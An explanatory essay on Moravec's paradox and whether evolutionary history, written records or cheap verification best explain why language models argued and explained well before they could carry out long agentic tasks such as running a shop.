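# Moravec's paradox as an explanation for language models' verbal strength and agentic weakness

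## What Moravec observed and how it is applied to language models

Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning was easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people manage without effort, were hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* contains its best-known statement. Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to bring a computer up to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage and disputes it, objecting among other things that nobody has ever tested it.

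Some writers on AI apply Moravec's observation, or something close to it, to language models, the neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to be useful. They think it accounts for why these models could argue and explain before they could reliably complete long jobs. Suppose someone asks a model to plan a small shop, and within a minute or so it produces a convincing document with suppliers, prices and a cash forecast. The same model then has to run the shop for a month, which includes ordering stock, answering customers, noticing that a delivery came up short and paying the rent on the right day. These writers expect the model to plan the shop well but run it badly.

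### What came first

Moravec had been making the point for some years before the book. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) recounts the history as he saw it from inside the laboratories. The first AI programs played games, proved theorems and solved narrow problems nearly as well as people "almost on the first try". His later essay *The Universal Robot* recalls that by 1965 programs were also solving calculus problems. At about that time, researchers began connecting cameras and mechanical arms to computers more powerful than those that had run the chess and calculus programs. They deliberately made the job easy by using bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop, but the system found and grabbed a block only sometimes, with luck.

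Robots on wheels did no better. Shakey, which the research institute SRI had running by about 1970, took around an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The Stanford Cart stopped to compute for about 15 minutes before each metre of travel and took about five hours to cross a large room. By contrast, an average computer in 1984 could add a million large numbers per second.

*Robots That Rove* also contains a thought experiment that resembles the shop more closely than the checkers example does. A robot is told to go down the hall to the third door, go in, find a cup and bring it back. Moravec writes out a sensible program for this, but the robot's door recogniser misses the second door because the light is poor and someone has hung garish posters on it. The robot then passes the correct door, mistakes the fourth for the third, and heads into a stairwell. It is saved by a separate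 process that constantly monitors for drops and takes control when the danger seems high enough.

The plan failed because every later step depended on the count being right. The real Cart had the same difficulty. A typical journey consisted of twenty one-metre moves, and Moravec notes that each had to be accurate for the journey to succeed. If each move had been 95% reliable, with independent errors and no way to repair them, the Cart would have finished only about 36% of its journeys (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times). Errors compound much less in a written shop plan, where a reader can skip a weak paragraph, than in a month of trading, although a shopkeeper can often notice and correct a mistake. Moravec himself emphasised surprise, and had already argued in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) that anything that moves through the world meets so many different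 situations that general techniques serve it better than highly specialised ones.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had reached a similar view at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) describes a late-1960s project in which he and Seymour Papert tried to make a robot build with children's blocks. The project took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs, some of which only used the fingers' sense of touch to confirm what the camera had detected. They found that "many everyday problems were much more complicated" than the puzzles and games adults consider hard.

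Minsky illustrates this with a builder who must not pick up a block that is already part of the tower. The builder has to remember what is already committed to another use, which has little to do with eyesight or dexterity. A shopkeeper who promises the last bicycle to two customers makes the same error as a builder who takes a block from the tower. Minsky's version of the observation therefore covers more than Moravec's sentence about one-year-olds, and it is closer to what people now say about language models.

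Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, emphasized what researchers had counted as intelligence. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002) he recalled that early AI researchers had taken it to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess or proving theorems. They did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room. This view led Brooks in the 1980s to set out to build machines that sensed and acted but had no reasoning component.

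### Why it came first

A reader can accept that the abilities arrived in this order without accepting any explanation for it. Moravec's own explanation was that evolution had refined perception and movement for a billion years but had hardly begun to refine abstract thought. He also pointed to slow hardware. In 1984 he estimated that vision programs on the computers of the day ran about 100,000 times slower than vertebrate vision, so even a well-designed program could not have kept up.

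Minsky argues that common sense is hard because it is so varied, an explanation that does not depend on evolution. According to *Uncommon Sense*, a later section of *The Society of Mind*, an expert needs a large amount of knowledge of relatively few kinds. A child building a house of blocks needs many kinds at once: shapes and colours, support and balance, space and time, and a way to keep track of what it is doing. Each kind needs its own form of representation and its own skills, and something has to manage them all.

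Minsky also offered an explanation for why this looks like a paradox. People notice their own mental processes mainly when these go wrong, so the ones that work flawlessly feel simple. He concluded that "we cannot trust our offhand judgments" about which of our activities are simple and which need complicated machinery. Because this is a claim about human intuition, it would remain true even if there were no systematic difference between how hard tasks are for machines and how hard they are for people.

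The idea was already familiar by 1983, when Allen Newell, another founder of the field, treated it as a myth. His *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* describes a belief that had grown up among researchers that the higher reasoning functions were relatively easy to automate and the functions people share with animals were very difficult.

### From predicting text to taking actions

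Developers train a language model in stages that reward different things. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of existing text from the tokens before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. The training text includes business plans, advice columns and retail textbooks, so a model that predicts them well has learned a good deal about what a shop plan contains.

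In the next stage, preference training, people or models standing in for them compare answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred answers. Usually a second network learns to predict the judges' choices, and its score serves as the reward. This stage turns a text predictor into something that answers questions helpfully and in a pleasant tone. It takes comparatively little computing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the additional computing needed to make a model competent at conversation at about 1%.

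The third stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program such as a test suite or a proof checker decides which attempts succeeded. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming well, but a shop plan can be checked only by running the shop or a simulation of it.

None of these stages by itself produces an agent. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task is done. The model only outputs text, but software turns some of that text into clicks, commands or purchases and feeds the results back to the model. *To Think Is Not to Do* (Chen, 2026), an essay by a writer at Mindify AI, describes the cycle as perceiving, deciding, acting, observing and correcting. Correction matters most for the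 shop, because the agent may place a sensible first order with a supplier and still have to respond when half of it fails to arrive.

A verbal task is one whose product is the text itself, such as an argument or an explanation. An agentic task is one whose success depends on the state of the world after many actions, regardless of what the agent said along the way. Both kinds of task can involve the same subject. Replying to an angry customer is a verbal task if a judge grades the text, but it is one step in an agentic task if the refund also has to reach the customer's account.

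An agent in this sense does not need a body. Long before language models, *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that researchers could study complete agents inside operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less than they do with robots. Still, extending Moravec's observation from robots to software agents is a big step, because his example was a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving, and a one-year-old could not run a shop.

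### The modern claim

Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has done the most to develop the modern version. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, separates Moravec's observation from his explanation, which Erdil thinks captures something important but is inadequate. He adds the availability of training data to the explanation, arguing that AI should learn to do a task early if evolution has not optimised people for it much and if AI systems can train on far more examples of it than a person sees in a lifetime. Language meets both conditions, so Erdil finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

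That is still a comparison between talking and moving. The essay lists software engineering and substantial parts of high-level management among the work that AI would automate relatively early, and both involve a lot of acting as well as talking. Erdil began to place agency itself on the hard side only in the following months. On a podcast from around early 2025, he and his Epoch AI colleague Matthew Barnett discussed why models had advanced quickly in mathematics and programming but not in planning and execution. Erdil said that in competitive programming, models had gone within five years from below the weakest human programmers to among the best in the world. He thought progress was nowhere near as fast in agency, which included adapting a plan when circumstances change and doing simple tasks competently.

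Barnett had been trying out Operator, a web-browsing agent. It kept returning to the same content, or got stuck on a landing page because the button to continue did not say "next". Barnett expected that a language model would give a reasonable answer if simply asked how to get past such a page.

The best-known statement of the view followed in April 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*. Erdil appeared with Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu told Patel that Moravec's paradox was "a very important framework" for their thinking about what AI is good at and where it lags. When Erdil said that models were still very far from being able to pick up an unfamiliar video game and play it, Patel countered that Anthropic's model, Claude, was playing Pokémon Red, apparently without any training on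 the game. Erdil replied that the internet is full of guides to the game, and that a player stuck in the cave called Mount Moon could ask Claude for help and probably get a decent answer. Yet when Claude was playing, it could stay stuck there for 48 hours. Patel said the model only had to connect its explicit knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard the connection in that exchange is to make. If it is a small missing piece, a model that writes a good shop plan is nearly able to run the shop and needs only some further training. But if making the connection is the difficult skill, we can infer little from the plan about how the month will go.

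Erdil used two short puzzles by Colin Fraser, who studies the limitations of language models, to argue that agents do not fail simply because long jobs overload their memory. In the first, one file in a numbered series contains a password and the rest are empty. Each command costs a dollar, and the model is told that whenever a file is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but the models, including ones built for complex reasoning, opened files at random until they found it. In the second puzzle, the password is worth three dollars and could be in any of ten files, each of which costs a dollar to open. Finding it costs about five dollars on average, so the sensible choice is to do nothing, but the models usually started opening files. These puzzles, like the Pokémon game and Barnett's browser, are anecdotes and cannot show how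 common such failures were, but they do suggest that the length of the tasks was not the only problem.

The modern claim has two parts. The first is that a language model that can explain or argue for a course of action as well as a competent person will often fail to carry it out, especially when it takes many steps. The second is that this happens because acting draws on abilities that are harder to build into machines, for Moravec's reasons or similar ones. People can accept the first part without the second, as Chen does. Chen describes models that explain a procedure flawlessly and then fumble it, and blames the training, which in Chen's view rewards "eloquence rather than effectiveness". That criticism fits pretraining and preference training better than it fits reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where an eloquent wrong answer gets no reward.

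"Models can talk but cannot act" was a fair rough summary of the anecdotes of early 2025, but anyone applying it to later models should check it first. Erdil complained to Patel that the agents of April 2025 could not even book a flight properly, but he expected them to manage it by the end of that year. Besiroglu thought that whatever unlocked agency might look fairly simple in hindsight, three or five years on. Patel cited measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to which the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the agents of December 2026 would handle tasks about seven times as long as those of April 2025 could.

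Both men named results that would change their minds. One of Besiroglu's was a model that could download an unfamiliar game, released too recently for its training data to include a tutorial, and play it to the end. The claim can therefore be tested, and two questions need evidence. The first is whether models are still better at talking than at acting when the two are compared on more than a handful of striking cases. If they are, the second is whether the long history of natural selection predicts this pattern better than what training data and feedback happen to make easy to learn.

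## The evolutionary explanation, applied to talking and acting

Moravec's explanation is based on how long natural selection has worked on a skill. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and *The Universal Robot* argues that large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for the job. Nobody finds this ability impressive, because all people and most animals have it. The rational thought that chess requires may be less than a hundred thousand years old. Moravec believed that the brain was badly organised for it and that people were, in an absolute sense, not very good at it, though this wasn't apparent until computers began to compete with them. On his account, it is therefore harder to build a robot that handles chess pieces as well as a person than a program that plays chess as well as a person, because people are much better at handling objects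 than at playing chess.

Moravec's "absolute" standard compares what the brain's hardware could do with what it delivers, whereas people normally judge a skill by comparing one person with another. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes a person doing arithmetic as using tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the same brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion a second and outperform the early computers a millionfold. William Shanks, who held the record for calculating pi by hand, spent several years on 707 digits, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong.

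According to Moravec, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. He based the last figure on an estimate of how much computing the brain does, not on tests of any skill, and he revised that estimate for decades.

### How much computing power would close the gap

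In this argument, evolution explains why the brain devotes so much computing to sight. The argument does not rule out machines catching up, and Moravec expected them to. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) compared vision research on the slow computers of the day to early aviation. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings later.

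Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. He estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the whole retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

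The weak step is extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain, which assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina does. Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, computed at the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one thirtieth efficient at chess, though many other fractions would also have been plausible. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his estimate had risen from one trillion operations a second in the 1970s to ten trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. By then he expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by about 2030.

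The computing argument also explained why robots had improved so little. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI laboratories moved to cheaper machines, and the power available to a single AI program stayed at around a million instructions a second. Machine object recognition later improved roughly as Moravec would have hoped, and quite suddenly, even though the human ability has hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind it. Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that it improved dramatically in about 2012, when researchers began using graphics processors to run methods whose scientific basis dated largely from the 1980s.

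Robots' movement did not improve as quickly. Erdil estimated that a single H100, a chip companies use to train and run AI models, has about as much raw processing power as a human brain. If slow hardware had been the only obstacle, robots connected to such chips should have moved as well as people by December 2024, when he was writing, but they did not. Erdil thought the remaining gap came from the quality of the brain's algorithms.

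### Erdil's repair

Erdil begins with the amount of information in a brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Erdil puts this at 400 megabytes, which is too low. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. His argument still holds, because the synapses would need more than 130,000 times as much storage as the genome. He also says a person's genome compresses to about 4 megabytes, but that figure covers only the differences between people, and the DNA that everyone shares also helps build brains.

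Moravec had already made a version of this argument by comparing people with insects. An insect has around 100,000 neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits, or thousands of bits per neuron, which is enough to specify each neuron's connections. A person has 100 billion neurons but a genome of only a few billion bits, well under one bit per neuron.

Erdil infers that evolution can have specified only the brain's general architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that everything else must be learned within a lifetime. On this view, evolution is like an engineer who designs a network and its training procedure, and growing up is like the training. Moravec's remark in *Mind Children* that a billion years of experience is encoded in the sensory and motor parts of the brain therefore can't be taken literally. The genome has no room for a record of that experience,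 although it has room for the design of a brain that learns to see and move unusually quickly. It may also have room for a good deal of ready-made skill, because a compact set of rules can generate a large and regular network without listing each connection. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth.

If a brain learns most of what it knows, we can estimate how much computation that learning takes. Erdil treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation, and synapses fire between 1 and 100 times a second on average. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so thirty years of learning takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Erdil judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 had used at least that many operations, and far more data than a person ever receives. He argues that these systems would already have been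 superhuman if their algorithms had been as efficient as the brain's.

This does not make the brain better at everything. Many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no person can do. Erdil proposes two conditions for identifying the tasks that the brain has especially good algorithms for. First, the task must be old, because selection is slow. Even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become predominant among bacteria in a laboratory. Second, being better at the task must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, since otherwise the extra time achieves nothing. Erdil gives basic communication as an example of an old skill that fails the second condition. Computers exchange information far faster than people do, and he suggests that selection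 did little to improve human communication because a good communicator gains little among bad ones.

Two steps in Erdil's argument are less secure than the arithmetic. First, he uses "algorithms" to mean whatever remains after accounting for computing and data, and he counts data mainly by quantity. Unlike most text, a child's data includes the results of its own actions, so some of what he credits to better algorithms could be a difference in the kind of data. Second, he has to assume that the early designs left room for improvement, since more time doesn't help once a design is as good as it can be. His evidence is that AI systems perform poorly at some of the tasks, which is close to the fact he is trying to explain, and he grants that it is not decisive.

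### Using human differences as a test

Nobody can observe how strongly selection acted on a skill in the past, so Erdil suggests using how much people vary in it as a proxy. Where selection was strong, people should end up much alike. He notes that nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. The larger the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, the less evolution has optimised the skill and the sooner AI should acquire it. He thinks the paradox seems paradoxical because people tend to take a large gap as a sign of difficulty. They rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling muscles, when the real order is the opposite.

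In the comments on Erdil's essay on the EA Forum, one reader objected that physical skill also varies enormously, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however long they trained. Another replied that the argument concerns things people have done for a very long time, such as walking and running, which excludes most of elite gymnastics. The marathon record is about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine, or 4.5 times as long, whereas an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much thinking time as a top player would still lose.

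The comparison is a bit loose, because a marathon measures time, while chess only limits it. A larger problem is that the reply works only if we already know which movements are ancient, which is what the test was supposed to tell us. Gymnasts balance, grip and land, which are all old abilities, but they combine them in routines that no ancestor needed. Whether such a task counts as old or new depends on whether we consider the whole routine or its parts. The same is true of most of the work that people want language models to do.

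### How old is talking?

Erdil counts language as a new skill in evolutionary time, and it is new compared with sight. But talking an angry customer out of a refund also takes other skills, some of them much older than language. *The Universal Robot* lists instincts that took millions of years to evolve, and one of them is knowing whether the animal facing us is a threat.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten brought together in a 1988 book, goes further. It holds that primates evolved large brains largely to deal with one another, by forming alliances, deceiving rivals and anticipating what others would do. If this is right, influencing others is millions of years older than speech and greatly benefited those who did it well, so it satisfies both of Erdil's conditions. His reason for exempting communication does not apply to manipulation,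 since a skilled manipulator can do very well among companions who are bad at it.

A 2011 theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber complicates the other half of Moravec's contrast. They argued that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments others make. This would explain why people do badly on abstract logic puzzles but reason better in a real dispute, and why they so easily find reasons for their own side. If Mercier and Sperber are right, selection may have strongly shaped reasoning, but for argument rather than formal logic. Machines would then still find formal logic easy, but persuasive argument would be harder for them. A defender of Moravec could reply that nobody argued before there was language, so the skill is valuable but not very old.

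A careful version of the evolutionary account might separate two skills that we call persuasion. Composing an argument is at most as old as language, but managing a particular person over several months probably draws on much older abilities, since it involves remembering slights and noticing when trust is weakening. On this account, we should expect models to be able to write a convincing letter to a supplier before they can manage a long relationship with one.

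### Natural language was one of the hard problems

This prediction is reasonable, but Moravec made a different one. In his 1998 article he imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. He placed arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and "social interaction" on the high peaks. He expected machines that could "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" only once the water had covered the highest peaks.

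Others in the field also considered language hard. In the 1980s researchers began to call a problem "AI-complete" if they believed solving it would require human-level general intelligence. Understanding natural language became a standard example, along with vision and coping with unexpected circumstances. Moravec had observed in the 1970s that programs could understand English only if the grammar and vocabulary were restricted, and he named common-sense reasoning, seeing and hearing as the tasks on which computers had been most disappointing.

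The two problems were connected, because ordinary conversation depends on knowing ordinary things. Moravec's example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it contained no knowledge of what a bicycle, a disease or a person was. The Cyc project was trying to supply such knowledge by hand and expected to need more than a hundred million logical statements. Moravec preferred to have robots develop it in stages, starting with basic physical abilities. In the plan he set out in 2000, robots would first learn to get around, then become able to learn from reward and punishment, and then simulate the objects and people near them. A robot at the third stage could explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner liked candlelit dinners. Powerful abstract reasoning would come last, and the simulator would give meaning to the symbols it used.

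Language models reached open-ended conversation without going through the earlier stages, which makes it hard to treat their fluency as a confirmation of Moravec's paradox. The same evolutionary explanation was used to class conversation with walking in 1998 and with the easier skills in 2024, after chatbots had become fluent. Erdil's ranking of language between chess and muscle control does fit the order in which machines mastered them, but his own proxy conflicts with that order. Almost every child learns to speak fluently without lessons, so if a narrow spread of ability is a sign of heavy optimisation, everyday speech should have been one of the last skills machines mastered. Ability in essay writing varies much more, so by the same proxy, writing a good essay should be easier for a machine than chatting.

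Language models also pose a problem for Narayanan's objection to Moravec. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. Language models learned to reason in words without first learning to see and move as animals do. Either their training text contains much of the older knowledge, or reasoning needs less of it than Narayanan suspected.

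### How old is acting?

Taken at face value, the evolutionary account implies that office work should be easy for AI, because evolution never selected humans for skills such as reconciling invoices. Erdil accordingly expected AI to take over software engineering fairly early. The account also implies that browsing the web should be easier for AI than conversation, because web pages are far newer than speech, yet Barnett watched a browsing agent get stuck on a landing page.

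Moravec's argument can therefore explain weak agents only through the abilities that using software depends on. Someone who runs a shop through a computer also has to keep a goal in mind through interruptions, notice when something has gone wrong and try something else. Animals were doing these things long before people ran shops. Moravec argued in 1984 that intelligence follows from mobility, because a creature that travels keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong response can kill it. Plants stay in place and show no tendency to evolve intelligence. Most molluscs are immobile or nearly so and show little intelligence, but their mobile relatives, the octopus and squid, have large brains and excellent eyes.

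One of Moravec's examples closely resembles what people want from an agent. In a film by Jacques Cousteau, an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl in various ways, goes back to its lair, and comes out to try again, repeating this for a long time. Finally it leaves the lair, wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. The octopus kept its goal through repeated failures and changed its method. Moravec put the last common ancestor of octopuses and people at about a billion years ago, before brains existed, so he thought their similar habits had evolved separately in response to the demands of a mobile life.

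In the strongest version of the extension, holding a goal, noticing failure and recovering from it meet both of Erdil's conditions, because they are old and have always mattered for survival. Ordinary competence at them varies little, since most adults can run a few errands and cope when a shop is closed. These abilities are also largely unconscious. A shopkeeper who senses that a delivery is too light might not be able to explain how. In a 1998 exchange with Hanson about what had held AI back, Moravec said that its founders had made a giant mistake in "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". On this view, using accounting software takes a small, recent skill built on abilities that are hundreds of millions of years old, and agents lack those older abilities.

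### Testing the extension

Not all animals have these abilities. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) describes a wasp that brings a paralysed caterpillar to her burrow, puts it down outside, opens the entrance and then drags it in. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a short way off while she is busy at the entrance, she fetches it and repeats the motions of opening the burrow, although it is already open. The cycle can apparently continue until the wasp or the experimenter is exhausted. Wasps are an old and very successful group, so natural selection can evidently produce animals that pursue a goal without noticing that they are making no progress. Flexible recovery may be old in octopuses, birds and mammals, but it does not come automatically with the ability to act. The octopus film is also a single anecdote, so it does not show how common such flexibility is.

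Moravec told the story because his imaginary cup-fetching robot had the same fault. Faced with a closed door that it could not open, it would say "knock knock" until somebody came. His remedy was a small program that detects repetition and produces a weak pain signal each time, so that the robot eventually does something else, as if bored. One early reader objected that this would also stop a robot whose job was to knock until it woke a sleeper. Detecting a loop is simple, but deciding whether it is pointless looks hard, because that requires some understanding of the goal. An agent that keeps returning to the same web page may need to do both.

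Even a long period of selection can produce something simple. A fairly simple drive may keep a hungry animal searching for food, with the rest learned. Erdil's genome argument makes this more likely, because everything evolution passed on, including the instructions for the rest of the body, had to fit into 750 megabytes. Moravec himself concluded in the 1970s that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, because it had evolved separately in molluscs and vertebrates. In about 1970, the robot Shakey's planning program could already revise a plan after an unexpected glitch, as long as it had an accurate account of what had happened.

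The early anecdotes about agents give the extension mixed support. Fraser's second puzzle, in which a password worth three dollars costs about five dollars to find, resembles a decision that foraging animals often face, whether food is worth the effort of getting it. Models that started opening files anyway were failing at an evolutionarily old skill, which fits the extension. But the models also failed the first puzzle, where they only had to infer from a stated rule that the password was in the last file. On Moravec's account, such simple formal deduction should be easy for machines.

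Erdil's proxy also gives conflicting results for longer jobs. Nearly everyone can run an errand, but people differ hugely in how well they run a company, and Erdil describes "massive variance" among senior managers. If we apply the proxy to whole jobs, AI should learn to run a company before it can reliably run an errand. But a manager needs every skill an errand-runner needs. If we apply the proxy to the skills each job requires, we can infer little from the wide differences between managers about when a machine could do the job.

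The most serious problem is that the extension dates talking and acting by different rules. It classes office work as old because the abilities beneath it are old, but classes talking as new because language is new, even though talking also relies on old abilities, such as reading intentions and judging whom to trust. Under a single rule, both should be hard if we date them by their underlying abilities, or both easy if we date them by the activity itself, so neither rule predicts a model that talks well and acts badly.

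A defender could reply that a machine can learn to talk well without the old abilities, because people have written down an enormous amount of talk. The defender could add that nobody has recorded in comparable detail how they kept a shop running from minute to minute. This would explain the asymmetry, but the explanation relies on what people happened to record, and it would work just as well if talking and acting were equally old.

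## The explanation from written records and cheap judging

The training account starts from the observation that people have written down a lot of talk but recorded little of their daily work. It holds that AI learns a skill early if people who use the skill leave a full record in text, and if a person or a program can judge an attempt quickly and easily. The record lets a model learn by imitation in pretraining, and quick, easy judging lets it practise afterwards.

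In this explanation, a skill's evolutionary age matters only if it affects how much people have written down or how easily anyone can judge the result.

Some skills meet one condition and fail the other. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could become superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, because a program can tell who has won. Essays have a vast written record, but no program can reliably decide whether an essay is good. In a talk reported by the investment firm Founder Collective, the AI researcher Jason Wei said that AI has mastered translation between the fifty or so biggest languages but does badly with Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, because too few examples exist. If people find a task easy, Wei also counts that as a sign that AI will improve at it quickly, which is the opposite of Moravec's rule.

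Narayanan suggests something similar in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A chess program gets immediate, accurate feedback on millions of games, but a model can't get such feedback on millions of legal arguments. He offers this as a possible explanation, along with the limits of what anyone knows about the world, and says that such an explanation would have nothing to do with biology.

### Is Polanyi a better ancestor than Moravec?

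In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. He could ride a bicycle without being able to explain how he kept his balance, and thought he might even have a completely wrong idea of how he did it. A teacher's instructions leave out some of this knowledge, and the pupil has to discover it. Medical students can read lists of symptoms, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside.

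The economist David Autor has used Polanyi's point to explain which jobs computers took over. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) explains that a programmer once had to specify every step and exception in advance, so computers could do only work whose rules somebody could state. Autor and others call this obstacle Polanyi's paradox, and a 2015 essay from IEET, a technology think tank, describes it as "very closely related" to Moravec's.

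For hand-written programs, Polanyi's point explains the order of events at least as well as natural selection does. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody could write down the rules for recognising a cup. This explanation also doesn't depend on an estimate of how long our ancestors had been able to see.

However, the tacit-knowledge explanation does not fit language models well. Autor groups making a persuasive argument and telling a joke with riding a bicycle, because people do all three without formally understanding how. Polanyi went further and argued that all understanding is tacit, including the understanding of words. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue, it loses its meaning. If tacit knowledge were still the obstacle, conversation should have been as hard for machines as cycling.

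Autor wrote in 2024 that AI was remarkably good at acquiring tacit knowledge, because it learned from examples, but untrustworthy with facts and numbers. Older computers had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

A machine can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules, but it needs the examples. A barrister may be unable to explain why a closing speech worked, but the court transcript contains every word of it. If a cyclist writes a few lines about a pleasant ride, they will contain almost nothing about balance. The training account therefore depends, as Polanyi's does, on what people put into words, but not on whether they can explain their skills. With that change, Polanyi's idea anticipates the condition about written records better than Moravec's does, though it contributes little on how easily results can be judged.

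Even the barrister's transcript doesn't record which sentence persuaded the jury, so a model that reads thousands of transcripts learns what such speeches are like without learning much about their effects. This matters little for writing a speech but much more for an agent.

### What it costs to judge an attempt

Judging an agent's work on a long task can cost far more than judging a paragraph. Suppose a developer pays human judges $20 an hour. Spending one minute judging a paragraph costs about $0.33, while supervising an agent through a 40-hour task costs $800, or 2,400 times as much. If training needs 100,000 judgments, the developer pays about $33,000 for the paragraphs and $80 million for the long tasks.

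The judge might instead inspect only the finished work. An hour's inspection would cost $20, sixty times as much as judging the paragraph. But the developer would have only one score for forty hours of actions, with little indication of when the work went wrong.

Software can take a long time to write and still be cheap to check. If a test suite takes ten minutes on a computer that costs $1 an hour, judging 40 hours of programming costs about $0.17, half the price of judging the paragraph. Someone has to write the tests first, but the developer can reuse them for every later attempt. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although any layperson can quickly see whether it works. By contrast, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years.

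Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five things that make a task easy to verify:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution;
- solutions can receive graded marks, so that training can favour the better of two imperfect attempts.

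Running a shop for a month does badly on most of these criteria. Everyone can agree that profit is good, but judging one attempt takes a month, and judging a hundred at once would require a hundred shops. The result is also noisy, because a good manager can lose money when the weather is bad.

Judging text can cost more than $0.33 if the judge cares about truth. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. In one minute a judge can tell whether a paragraph is convincing, but often not whether it is right. If the training account is right, models should therefore become convincing before they become accurate. Experiments on persuasion can test whether preference training contributes to this.

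Tasks can be hard to judge for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the post expected AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. The $800 task is one of these, and a rich enough developer can pay for it. Money helps less when competent judges disagree about what counts as good work.

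### Practice and the real world

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made judging the centre of the explanation in November 2025. He argued in *Verifiability* that the best guide to whether computers would take over a job in the 1980s was whether someone could specify it as a set of rules, while for AI it is whether someone can verify the result. He says the environment in which a model practises needs to let it start again after each attempt, allow a great many attempts, and reward them automatically.

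According to Karpathy, models must learn tasks that fail these requirements through "generalization fingers crossed" or through imitation, which he calls a weaker means. But language models got most of their fluency from imitation, before developers made much use of checkable rewards. Verifiability explains their later surge in mathematics and programming better than it explains their fluency, so the written record has to remain a separate condition.

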